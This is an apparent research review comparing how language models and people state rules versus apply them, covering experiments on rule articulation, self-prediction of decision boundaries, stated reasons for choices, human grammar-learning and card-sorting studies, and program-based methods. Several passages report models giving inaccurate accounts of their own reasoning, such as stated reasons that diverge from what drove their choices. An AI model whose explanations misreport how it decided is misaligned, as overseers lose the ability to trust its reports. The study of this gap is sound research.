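The model may not really have learned the rules it couldn't state. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning without one kind of altered string and then tested the model on that kind. It scored above 90% on all ten rules when the omitted strings contained instructions, on six when they had extra spaces, and on three when they had formatting marks such as asterisks. Its actual rules may therefore have been messier than the intended ones, in which case no short sentence would have described them exactly. This doesn't fully account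 for the model's incorrect explanations, though, because they were wrong about the ordinary examples too.

### A classifier with no words attached

Sherburn and colleagues suggest a reason why fine-tuning might teach a model to classify but not to explain. Near the end of its computation, a language model has a vector *h* that represents the text so far. A linear classifier multiplies each number in *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

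*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The label is True if *s* is positive and False otherwise. Fine-tuning GPT-3 might do little more than add a classifier like this, by finding weights *w* that pick out a signal already present in *h*. The parts of the model that produce sentences would stay the same, so the model would be no better at describing the rule than before.

The researchers didn't test this idea. The word W changed from problem to problem, so fixed weights couldn't store "lizard" or "frog". To fit their experiment, earlier layers would have to compare the new string with the examples in the prompt, and the classifier would only read off the result. Work on task vectors suggests that models can compress examples in this way without putting anything into words.

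One way to test the hypothesis would be to fine-tune only the last layer and see whether classification improves as much as it does with full fine-tuning. Even if it did, the hypothesis wouldn't explain everything. Before fine-tuning could have added a classifier, GPT-3 already labelled strings well on its three best rules but stated them correctly only 7% of the time.

### Stating the rule before the answer

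GPT-4 appears much better at stating its rule in an experiment from *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025). The model reads descriptions of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and has to work out which are "wudsy", an invented adjective. It sees 25 sets of one to five objects, and gets the correct labels for each set before moving on to the next. Of the 112 rules in the experiment, 34 are propositional, meaning they depend only on an object's own features, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 are first-order rules, which can also depend on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object".

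GPT-4 first did the task by giving only labels. In a second experiment, it had to write down its rule for each new set before labeling its objects. The table shows the results in percent, with accuracy measured on the last quarter of the objects.

| | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, labels only | 98.7 | 73.7 |
| Accuracy, rule stated first | 93.4 | 68.7 |
| Labels that agree with the stated rule | 96.3 | 95.5 (sample of 16 rules) |
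| Final stated rule equivalent to the true one | 44.1 | 0 |

GPT-4's labels nearly always agreed with its stated rule, yet its final rule matched the true one for only 15 of the 34 propositional rules. That count may be too high, because a rule counted as a match if it fitted all the labels GPT-4 had seen, even though it could still be wrong about other objects.

Many of the wrong rules were good approximations. When the true rule was "blue or green", GPT-4 left out blue circles, but its rule still fitted 95% of the labels. When the true rule was "the only blue object", it wrote "small blue (rectangle or triangle)", which fitted 82%. It tended to handle first-order rules by combining the features of objects that had been labelled wudsy, and none of its final rules compared one object with another.

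Loo and colleagues argue that a common representation behind both the stated rule and the labels best explains such high consistency. But the prompt asked for the rule first, so GPT-4 could read its stated rule and apply it as though someone else had written it. The 96.3% may measure how well GPT-4 applies a written rule rather than its insight into how it was already labeling the objects. GPT-4 couldn't apply its own MiniSCAN grammars reliably, but checking whether an object is small and blue is far easier. With only two possible labels, even an unrelated rule would match many of GPT-4's labels by chance.

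The accuracy scores suggest that the stated rules don't describe how GPT-4 labels objects when it isn't asked for a rule. On propositional rules, it mislabelled 1.3% of objects when it gave labels alone and 6.6% when it stated a rule first. If it had used the same rules both times, the two error rates should have been about equal. In MIRAGE, GPT-4o's accuracy also dropped when it had to state a rule before answering. GPT-4 may normally use something more accurate than the rules it writes, or writing a rule may commit it to a bad guess it would otherwise have avoided. Asking for the labels first, and for the rule in a separate prompt, would be a better test of whether a model can state the rule it uses.

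### Asking after the test

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave GPT-4o and o3-mini text versions of three classic experiments in which people learn artificial languages, and asked the models questions afterwards.

In the first, the models read passages containing nine invented nouns. In one version, five nouns took the plural ending "-ka" and four had irregular endings. In the other, three took "-ka" and six were irregular. Each model then supplied plurals for six new nouns and explained how it had chosen them. There were 15 runs per version.

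| Model and version | New nouns given "-ka" | Runs that named "-ka" as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five regular nouns | 42% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-4o, three regular nouns | 5% | 0 of 15 |
| o3-mini, five regular nouns | 76% | 10 of 15 |
| o3-mini, three regular nouns | 57% | 7 of 15 |

The rules the models could state mostly matched how they had answered. o3-mini used "-ka" more than GPT-4o did and named it more often. Within a single version, runs that recognised a pattern also tended to use "-ka" more, with a correlation of 0.66 for o3-mini in one version and 0.53 for GPT-4o in the other. The main exception is that GPT-4o, with five regular nouns, used "-ka" for many of the new nouns but never identified it as the regular ending.

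The second experiment used sentences in which certain marker words go with certain content words. GPT-4o could describe the two classes of word but not which markers went with which content words. o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence, including the grammatical ones. Its explanation was that it had no general rule and had looked for exact matches with the example sentences. This explanation seems accurate, so o3-mini articulated its rule well even though the rule was wrong.

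In the third experiment, the models learned which strings of letters were allowed by a simple grammar and by a more complex one. Both models learned the simple grammar better and answered more questions about it correctly.

These results still don't show that the models had special access to their own processes. The questions came in the same conversation as the test, so a model could read its earlier answers and look for a pattern in them, as an outside observer might. The evidence is also thin, because the 15 runs in the plural experiment used only three orderings of the passages, and o3-mini ran at low reasoning effort.

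### Rules learned through fine-tuning

If a model learns a rule through fine-tuning and the test prompt contains no examples or earlier answers, it can't work out the rule by rereading them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 19 mathematical functions with meaningless names. Each training example was a short piece of Python code that applied a function to a number and gave the output, such as 6 for *f*(19), but never stated what the function did. When asked what *f* computes, the model could often answer "x // 3" (divide by 3 and round down). It could also work out the input from the output, which the training had never required.

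A model might produce a common formula such as *x* + 14 regardless of what it had learned. To check for this, the researchers measured how often the model gave the correct definition of one function when they asked about a different one. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 did substantially better than this baseline, although it failed to learn some of the functions.

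GPT-3.5 showed the same ability on the other tasks. After training only on distances between "City 50337" and cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, it could identify the city as Paris and name a food that people eat there. After training on individual coin flips, it could tell whether a coin was biased. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, it could still list both.

GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given the examples in the prompt instead of through fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on three of the five tasks. The comparison favours fine-tuning, which used thousands of examples per function, while the prompt held at most 200. Treutlein and colleagues also chose the tasks to demonstrate learning from fine-tuning and didn't allow chain-of-thought. Still, going from ten examples in the prompt to 200 hardly helped, so the number of examples probably wasn't the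 main problem.

Models can also describe behaviour they learn this way. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that a model could describe the behaviour shown in its fine-tuning examples, even though the examples did not contain that description.

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reports much worse results for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The experiments trained them to answer without chain-of-thought. There were four tasks:

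- The model sorts a list of numbers in increasing order.
- The model gets two Greek letters and has to name a colour. One table gives each letter a number and another gives each number a colour. If alpha is 9 and beta is 4, the answer is the colour for 5, the difference between them. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables change every time.
- The model plays Hot Square Capture, an invented game on a four-by-four board in which a piece can capture only from alternate squares, laid out like the dark squares of a chessboard.
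- The model finds the best first move in chess puzzles.

The models became better at all four tasks but could explain only sorting. In the invented game, for example, they made up rules about which moves were valid. Even the correct explanations of sorting may have been guesses, since increasing order is the most obvious way to sort a list. In a variant of the colour task where the hidden step was addition, the trained models often stated the step correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before training, which shows how easily guessing can look like articulation.

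In a further experiment, both models learned the game Hot Square Capture by trial and error and could reason in words before each move. They learned to play but still couldn't state the rules, and gpt-oss-20b repeatedly wrote that it didn't know them. Its reasoning was often incoherent, which suggests that training a model to get right answers doesn't necessarily make its written reasoning describe how it gets them.

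### Why the results differ

Model size is one possible reason for the difference. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, while the models in the 2026 experiments had only 8 billion and 20 billion parameters.

The tasks also differed in what the models had to describe. The name "Paris" and the formula "x // 3" are short, and GPT-3.5 had learned both before fine-tuning, so it only had to connect a new label to one of them. Hot Square Capture has several unfamiliar rules, and a strong chess move may not follow from any rule short enough to state.

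Narrow training may matter too. The models in the 2026 experiments often did badly when a task changed slightly. After learning to sort lists, for example, they had trouble inserting a number into a sorted list. A model that can't use what it learned in a slightly different task probably can't use it in an explanation either. GPT-3.5, by contrast, could use its new functions in several kinds of question.

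A commenter on the LessWrong post offers another explanation, that a model that learns to choose riskier lotteries can adopt a familiar type of character, the risk-taker, and then describe itself as one. There is no familiar type of person who sees two Greek letters and subtracts their numbers, so the model may learn this as a habit unconnected to how it describes itself. This explanation fits the findings about learned behaviour, but it explains less about the functions and the mystery city, where the model described something other than itself. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

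### Knowing where an answer would change

A model that can't state its rule might still be able to predict how it would treat a similar case. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3. In one task, a model judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers gave the model all 1,600 possible combinations and recorded every answer, which gave them a more complete picture of its rule than most experiments provide. They did the same for predicting a person's income from age and education, and heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

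After each answer, they asked for a counterfactual, which is a changed version of the input that would have led the model to give the opposite answer. They then tried this version on the model in a fresh prompt. A counterfactual is valid if the answer really does change. Its excess distance measures how much further it goes than necessary:

excess distance = *d*(*z*, *z*′) − *d*(*z*, *z*\*)

Here *z* is the original input, *z*′ is the model's counterfactual, and *z*\* is the closest input that would have changed the answer. The distance *d* is the average change across all features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range.

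When o3 was simply asked for a counterfactual, its answers were always valid but overshot by an average of 16% of the full range for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. Asked how to push a house above $1.5 million, it gave the largest possible house 46% of the time. That answer shows that o3 predicts higher prices for bigger houses, but not the size at which its prediction would cross $1.5 million.

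When the models were then asked for the smallest change that would work, their average share of valid counterfactuals on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across the tasks, only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals were valid, although the valid ones overshot by no more than about 2%. The models seem to pick the right direction for a change but the wrong size. On average, they found the exact smallest change 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

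The test is harsh because a counterfactual that falls just short of the boundary counts as invalid. A model that estimated the boundary roughly correctly and placed its counterfactuals right at that estimate would fall short about half the time. A validity of 36% isn't far below the 50% this would produce, though some scores were much lower, such as 15% for Llama 3.3 70B on house prices. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distance only for valid counterfactuals, so the measure doesn't show whether the invalid ones were near misses.

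They examined two other explanations. One was that a model's boundary might shift from one prompt to the next, but 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals remained invalid across all 50 rewordings of the income question. The other was that the models might judge distance badly. The non-reasoning models did, but o3 picked the closest of four options in all 1,000 trials.

The reasoning written by a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 suggests a different cause. In the 30 cases the researchers read, the model compared distances well but treated the predictor as an outside system and never tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised the share of valid counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation. Reasoning models did no better overall than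 the others.

### Naming the reason for a choice

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models for much less than a full rule. A model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then named the attribute that mattered most. Other problems involved public policies or software. These choices have no correct answer, so the researchers had to infer each model's priorities from what it chose. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a choice between two options:

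log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

In this formula, *p* is the probability that the model picks option A, *d*ᵢ is how many levels A is ahead of B on attribute *i*, and *β*ᵢ is the weight of that attribute. The constant *β*₀ represents any general preference for A. The driver of a choice is the attribute whose term *β*ᵢ*d*ᵢ contributes most toward the option chosen.

Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. If A is one level ahead on efficacy, B is two levels ahead on safety, and nothing else differs, then efficacy contributes 2 in favour of A and safety contributes 3 in favour of B. The regression therefore predicts B, and safety is the driver even though efficacy has the larger weight.

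The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the one driving its choices only 61.0% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in fewer than 1% of cases.

The 61.0% figure is hard to interpret. It makes the models look worse than they are, because when the regression predicts the wrong choice, its driver supports the option the model rejected, while the model's reason will normally support the option it chose. But guessing also scores well, because only attributes that favour the chosen option are plausible reasons, and there are often just one or two. If the researchers sampled all levels evenly, naming one of those attributes at random would match the driver of a given choice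 at least 59% of the time.

It is more informative to compare the attribute the model named with the one that most influenced the choice it actually made. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in importance, the model named a different attribute 42% of the time, compared with only 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Many of the mismatches therefore seem to involve two good reasons of nearly equal importance.

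The researchers also tested removing an attribute from the prompt in 314 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the driver. Removing the driver changed the model's choice 59% of the time, while removing the attribute the model named changed it 36% of the time. The regression was therefore a better guide to what influenced the choice than the model's own account. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because models often chose differently when given the same problem again or in a different order.

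Reasoning generally made the stated reasons more accurate. For GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B, the stated reasons matched the driver of their choices more often with reasoning on all three topics, by an average of 11 percentage points. GPT-5-mini reached 85% on policies. Ministral-3-14B got worse on all three topics, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model whose choices were also harder to predict. These models are all fairly small, so stronger ones may do better.

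This improvement is ambiguous in the same way as GPT-4's consistency with its stated rules. A reasoning model may compare the attributes in writing before it chooses, then take its reason from that text. If the written comparison determined the choice, the reason is accurate, but this is little evidence of whether the model could explain a choice it made without writing anything down.

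## Whether the same gaps appear in people

Some researchers who study models assume that people can use the rules they state. Mancoridis and colleagues, for example, did so when they treated a correct definition as a sign of understanding. A model that applies a rule it can't state also looks odd if we assume that people can describe the rules they follow. Psychologists have reported exceptions to both assumptions since the 1960s, although some disappeared when researchers asked their questions differently.

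### Classifying strings from a hidden grammar

Native speakers judge sentences of their own language consistently but often can't explain their judgements, or explain them wrongly, as Sawyer (1996) notes in *Implicit and Explicit Learning in Psychology and SLA*. The psychologist Arthur Reber studied this in the laboratory in 1967 using artificial grammars. An artificial grammar is a small diagram that shows which letters can follow which, and every path through it spells a legal string. One of Reber's grammars allows MTTVRX and VXM but not MVRTR.

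In a typical experiment, people study strings that follow a grammar. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules and asks them to sort new strings into legal and illegal ones. They usually get 60% to 70% right, where guessing would give 50%, yet they can't describe the grammar. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted its structure.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, proposed that people were instead learning which pairs of letters appear next to each other. They gave some students 20 legal strings to study for ten minutes, and others only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The students who saw only pairs couldn't have learned the grammar, but they scored 57% on the test, against 60% and 63% for two groups who saw whole strings.

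Even this small difference came from strings that began with a forbidden letter, an error nobody could detect from a list of pairs. Without those strings, the pairs group scored 61% and the others averaged 59%. Someone who knew every permitted pair and first letter would have classified all but one of the 50 test strings correctly, so the test could hardly distinguish knowledge of pairs from knowledge of the grammar.

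A second experiment tested knowledge of pairs and positions separately. Some illegal strings contained a forbidden pair, and others contained only permitted pairs, with one in the wrong place. Students rejected the first kind about 20 percentage points more often than legal strings, but the second kind only 7 points more often. The smaller difference was still better than chance, so students had learned a little about position, mostly at the start of a string.

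Perruchet and Pacteau then tested whether people know which pairs they have seen. Another 58 students studied the whole strings and rated all 25 possible pairs from "sure no" to "sure yes". The researchers used each student's ratings to simulate a simple strategy of rejecting any string that contains an unrecognised pair. On the original test, the simulation rejected illegal strings 19 points more often than legal ones, compared with 17 points for real students. The researchers had set the cutoff for "unrecognised" so that the simulation rejected about as many strings as students did, but this didn't guarantee that it would reject the illegal ones.

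Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings could account for how well they classified whole strings.

Reber had evidence against this explanation. When people rearranged scrambled letters into legal strings, the frequencies of the letter pairs they produced correlated with those in the grammar as a whole (0.72) but not with those in the strings they had studied (0.04). This seems to show that they had learned something deeper than the examples. But Perruchet and Pacteau pointed out that the scrambled letters made pairs that were common in the full grammar more likely. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* later reported the same pattern of correlations in people who had studied only a list of pairs, which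 undermines Reber's interpretation.

In 1994 the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John turned criticisms like these into two requirements for any claim of unconscious learning. The researcher has to ask about the information people used, and the question has to be sensitive enough to detect what they know. Asking people to describe a grammar fails the first requirement if they were using letter pairs, and it may fail the second because people often recognise things they wouldn't think to mention. A recognition test, however, can overestimate conscious knowledge, because a pair can feel familiar to someone who has no conscious memory of it.

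Reber's participants, then, may not have failed at articulation, because they were asked about the experimenter's rule rather than their own. The scoring in ArticulateRules accounted for this kind of mismatch. Still, recognising a letter pair on a list is much easier than stating a rule, so these experiments don't show that people could have put their strategy into words.

### The reasons people give for their choices

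People can also be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about what would be a sensible reason for it. As evidence, they noted that people who only hear about a situation tend to suggest the same reasons as the people who were in it.

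The stocking study is weaker evidence than it first seems. A shopper might compare the pairs from left to right and keep the latest one unless it looks worse. This shopper would usually choose the rightmost pair without treating position as a reason, and "the knit looked good" might be an honest report of the comparison. The question about position would then concern something the shopper hadn't used, as Reber's question about the grammar may have.

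People clearly don't have perfect self-knowledge either. Without people's scores on the same choices, it's hard to say whether the models in Freedman and Toni's experiment misreported their reasons more than people would.

### Naming one rule and sorting by another

The opposite failure, stating a rule without applying it, is best known from card sorting. The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner (1963) gave patients the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which cards vary in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The patient places each card under one of four key cards and hears only "right" or "wrong". After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner changes the sorting rule without saying so. Patients who had lost tissue from part of the frontal lobes kept using the old rule far more than patients with damage elsewhere. Some patients with such frontal damage could reportedly say that they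 were sorting wrongly, or even how they should be sorting, while they kept using the old rule.

This test measures two abilities at once, because the patient has to infer the new rule from feedback before applying it. A patient who says "wrong" may only be repeating what the examiner said. A version for children tells them the rule, so they only have to apply it.

Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanya Rapus reported in 1996 that many three-year-olds could answer questions about a new sorting rule correctly and still sort by the old one. Suppose a child has to sort blue trucks and red stars into two trays, one showing a blue star and the other a red truck. A blue truck goes with the blue star in the colour game and with the red truck in the shape game. Three-year-olds usually manage whichever game comes first but have trouble switching. A child who started with the colour game might point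 to the right tray when asked where trucks go in the shape game, then put a blue truck with the blue star.

Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys (2001) noticed that answering the question was easier than sorting the card. "Where do trucks go in the shape game?" doesn't mention colour, so it gives no cue for the old rule, but a blue truck's colour and shape match different trays. Munakata and Yerys therefore put the same conflict into the question by asking where the *blue* trucks go in the shape game. Children then made the same mistake in answering as in sorting, so the gap between what they knew and what they did disappeared.

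One explanation is that the child remembers the new rule only weakly. The simple question doesn't evoke the old rule, so any memory of the new one is enough to answer it. Sorting a card, or answering a question that mentions both colour and shape, requires that memory to be stronger than the pull of the old rule. A child whose memory is weaker than that pull will answer the simple question correctly and get the other two wrong, so this explanation doesn't require separate systems for knowing and acting.

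Other psychologists accept that conflict matters but disagree about why. Some think the child remembers the rule but can't stop attending to the old feature. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules*, Zelazo thinks three-year-olds hold both rules but lack a higher rule for choosing between them. In *The development of executive function in early childhood*, Zelazo, Muller and colleagues (2003) found that most three- to four-year-olds failed the standard task but could usually follow four rules that didn't conflict, so the number of rules doesn't seem to be the main difficulty.

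Conflict with an earlier rule may not explain every gap of this kind. *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action* describes an experiment in which children sorted things into categories, such as things found inside and outside the house. The two younger groups did better on a test of their knowledge than on sorting, while three-year-olds did equally well on both. In a second experiment, children aged about two years and eight months did no better at sorting when they had help remembering, which counts against poor memory as the cause. But each group had only 12 children, and the two tasks may have differed in difficulty for reasons other than memory.

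### Making the two tests equally hard

The card-sorting result applies to any two tests. Suppose a single ability determines success on both, and a person passes a test when their ability exceeds its difficulty. Everyone whose ability falls between the two difficulties will pass the easier test and fail the harder one. Their scores will look like evidence of two abilities when there is only one. A gap is therefore evidence of separate abilities only if the two tests are equally hard.

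Making two tests equally hard means giving the easier one the same kind of difficulty as the harder one. Munakata and Yerys's comparison is convincing because they added to their question the same conflict that made the card task hard. The gap would also have disappeared if they had asked the question in a language the children didn't speak, but that difficulty would have had nothing to do with the card task.

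By this standard, many of the gaps found in models are hard to interpret. A model that labels strings True or False gets half of them right by guessing, but a model that has to write out the rule can almost never guess it. Defining a term is like answering the simple question about trucks, while writing an example that meets several unrelated constraints is more like sorting the card. MIRAGE's test with corrupted examples doesn't show whether stating a rule and answering were equally hard. GPT-3's failure in ArticulateRules is better evidence of a gap, because GPT-3 also failed on a question with two options, which is as easy to guess as a True or False label.

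Another approach is to check whether models rank differently on the two tasks. If one model is much better than another at stating rules but no better at answering, a single ability can't easily explain both results, however hard each test is. On MIRAGE's eight-number lists, GPT-4 stated far more of the rules than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude answered slightly more of the new lists correctly. This suggests that stating and answering draw on partly different abilities, unless the request for a rule suited GPT-4 better.

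### Where the comparison breaks down

If people show the same gap, it isn't peculiar to language models, but it may still have a different cause in people. Perruchet and Pacteau collected the study sheets before the test, so a student who couldn't describe the strings may have forgotten them, whereas a model that learns from examples in its prompt can consult them all while it writes its answer. A weak memory of the new rule might also explain why a three-year-old sorts wrongly, but it's a less natural explanation for a model's errors when the rule is in the prompt. Interference from an older habit applies better to models, since GPT-3.5 had much more trouble adding in unfamiliar number bases than in base 10.

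People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and some models make similar mistakes. Loo and colleagues point out that people's mistakes may come from biases that interfere with sound logical abilities. It isn't clear whether the same is true of models or whether their logic is harder to separate from the subject matter.

A model learns to explain its choices from text written by people, including their accounts of their own choices. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that many of those accounts are plausible guesses, the model could learn to make equally plausible guesses without learning anything about its own processes.

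Giving people and models the same two tests helps, but tests that are equally hard for people may not be for a model. In one task from the text adventure by Zheng and colleagues, people did as well at playing the game as at stating the rule, while GPT-OSS-120B did far worse at playing. The gap appears specific to the model, but a cap on reply length constrained it, and people faced no equivalent limit.

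## Methods that tie a model's answers to the rule it states

A developer can make a model's answers agree with its stated rule by changing either the answers or the statement. If a model states that it refuses to write insults and then writes one, the developer could train it to refuse or train it to admit that it writes insults. Both would raise consistency, but only training it to refuse makes the model apply the rule it stated. Training it to admit the behavior improves articulation instead.

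Most methods involve no training. They leave the model as it is and give part of the work to something else, usually a program.

### Running the rule as a program

If a model misapplies its own rules, the simplest fix is to have something else apply them. Iterative hypothesis refinement and SolverLearner both do this. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) also does this, for grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). For each puzzle, GPT-4 wrote 64 candidate rules in English and condensed them into eight. It then wrote eight Python programs for each rule, and a computer ran the programs on the puzzle's examples. If no program reproduced every example, GPT-4 used the errors to revise its code, up to three times. The program that fitted the most examples produced the answer.

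When GPT-4 stated rules in English and then wrote programs to apply them, it solved 30% of 100 ARC puzzles, up from 17% when it answered directly. A similar procedure raised its accuracy on 100 List Functions puzzles from 31% to 69%. When GPT-4 wrote programs without first stating rules in English, it scored 23% on ARC and 59% on List Functions, so the English rules helped too.

In a version of the experiment where people wrote the rules, GPT-4 solved 19% of the ARC puzzles when it applied the rules itself and 45% when it turned them into programs. This is the clearest evidence about rule application, but some of the difference comes from having more attempts, since GPT-4 could try eight programs on the examples and then revise them. Without revisions, the programs solved 38%.

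More than half the puzzles went unsolved even with human-written rules. One of these rules mentioned a "color pattern on the left side", and GPT-4's program wrongly treated the first three columns as the pattern. GPT-4's own rule for the same puzzle mentioned a 3x3 coloured square, which led to a correct program.

A rule like "grant any reasonable request for more time" is much harder to write as a program. Python has operations for taking the first item of a list or recolouring a cell, but none for deciding what is reasonable. A programmer could substitute a measurable test, such as whether the request is for less than a week, but the program would then reject a request from someone in hospital who needs ten days. Wang and colleagues suggest calling other models for tasks that are hard to express in code. The program could call a language model to judge whether each request is reasonable,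 but then a language model is interpreting the rule again and may misapply it.

Testing on examples also works less well for yes-or-no decisions. In the grid puzzles, a program that fitted all the examples almost always got the test right, because a wrong program is very unlikely to reproduce several whole grids by luck. With five yes-or-no cases, a rule no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 32 chance of fitting them all, so about two out of 64 such rules would pass.

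### Examples that may be wrong

Testing a rule on examples also assumes that the examples are right. A single wrong example badly degraded the refinement loop that Qiu and colleagues used. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a method called Sample-steered Rule Refinement to handle wrong examples. The model writes one rule from each of several random subsets of the examples and one from the full set, all as Python functions. A computer runs these functions and keeps the one that fits the most examples. The model is then given some cases that this rule gets right and some that it gets wrong, and proposes a revision. The revision replaces the old rule only if it fits more examples.

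The subsets give the model a chance to work from only correct examples. If one of ten examples is wrong and each subset contains five, half of the possible subsets leave out the wrong one. With five random subsets, the chance that at least one has no wrong examples is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

With one bad example in ten, GPT-4o solved 57% of List Functions puzzles using this method, compared with 42% when it took a majority vote over several chains of thought and 40% when it revised its rule using its own feedback. In base-8 addition, the three methods scored 51%, 6% and 18%, respectively. Much of the gain came from the subsets, since the best rule before any revision solved 54% of the List Functions puzzles and 40% of the base-8 problems.

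Li and colleagues also suggest that noisy examples change which rules a model considers, an effect they call hypothesis drift. When models failed, they often fell back on a familiar rule. GPT-4o described addition in base 7 or 9 as base-8 addition, or as decimal addition plus a constant. Models also mistook the Atbash cipher, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, for the better-known Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places.

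Overall accuracy can hide these changes. Without the new method, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of 100 Atbash puzzles with clean examples and 65 with one bad example in ten. But 15 puzzles went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the bad examples, because models often state different rules when they see the same puzzle twice. For the other models, though, more results changed on most tasks as the share of bad examples rose, so the bad examples must cause some of the changes.

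Sample-steered Rule Refinement still favours whichever rule fits the most examples. If one example in ten is wrong, the true rule fits nine, while a rule with an exception for the wrong example fits all ten. The search could stop as soon as a rule fits nine, but choosing that threshold requires knowing roughly how many examples are wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test ambiguous rules such as social norms. Such rules would be harder still, because an example that breaks the pattern might be a mistake or a legitimate exception.

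### Separating the search for a rule from its use

A model that finds, applies and repairs a rule in one long conversation can easily abandon the rule and patch its answer instead. Zhu (2026), in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, tried to prevent this with a method called Hourglass reasoning, which splits the work into separate calls to the model with no shared conversation:

1. In the first call, the model writes a description of how to read the inputs, along with rough notes on the examples.
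2. The second call uses both to write a rule for turning inputs into outputs. The notes then go no further.
3. The third call turns the description and the rule into a program.
4. If the program gets an example wrong, a fourth call revises the description and the rule, then writes a new program from scratch.

The description and the rule serve as a bottleneck, meant to carry everything the model has worked out from one stage to the next. The bottleneck is only partial, because every call also includes the original examples.

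Zhu compared hourglass reasoning with Self-Refine, in which the model revises its program directly. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, GPT-5.5's first-run score rose from 51.9% with Self-Refine to 60.6% with hourglass reasoning, and its score when the best of five runs counted rose from 62.8% to 76.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 54.4% to 62.4% on the first run and from 76.9% to 86.7% on the best of five. Hourglass reasoning used about three times as many tokens per run with GPT-5.5 and twice as many with Gemini, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

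The separation seems to matter more than the stated rule. When the repair stage received only the program, without the description or rule, GPT-5.5's first-run score dropped by just 2.5 points and Gemini's rose by 10.4. When the models had to write the same description and rule within a single conversation, both scored lower than with ordinary Self-Refine, and GPT-5.5 fell to 41.5%. Asking a model to state its rule does little to make it follow that rule.

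Stating rules did even more harm on 144 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which a solver infers how an unfamiliar language works from a few translations. The model could state the rules only in words, and a separate call to the model applied them. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved on the first run and in the best of five runs.

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
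|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 58.3 / 67.4 | 64.6 / 68.1 |
| Self-Refine | 25.0 / 27.8 | 32.6 / 33.3 |
| Hourglass | 46.5 / 63.1 | 63.1 / 79.9 |

Zhu attributes the collapse under Self-Refine partly to lossy compression. When a model puts a rule into words, it may leave out details it picked up from the examples, and each revision can lose more. This would fit the MIRAGE results, in which GPT-4o also did worse when it had to state a rule before answering.

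The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and the scoring puts worded rules at a disadvantage. Before an answer could count, the model had to use the rule to reproduce two withheld translations exactly, and then two more in a second round. A model that independently got each translation right 90% of the time would pass all four checks only 66% of the time. Zhu describes no such check for direct answering. But Self-Refine and Hourglass reasoning faced the same checks, so the checks can't explain the large gap between them.

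### Letting a formula weigh the rules

Many judgements depend on several considerations that can conflict. In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models write rules for tasks such as spotting fake reviews, detecting stress in online posts and predicting which of two tweets people will share more. One rule was that tweets with stronger emotional language are more likely to be retweeted. A program can't easily apply such a rule, so the language model judges each text by one rule at a time. It gives +1 or −1 depending on which answer the rule supports, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply.

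Logistic regression, which Freedman and Toni used to work out what drove a model's choices, then fits a formula that weights each rule and turns the judgements into a probability for each answer. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. The model then receives the 20 training examples that the formula got most wrong and writes new rules to cover them. The process repeats with at most ten rules at a time.

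In RLIE the regression makes the choice itself, so the weights are an exact account of how the system combined the judgements.

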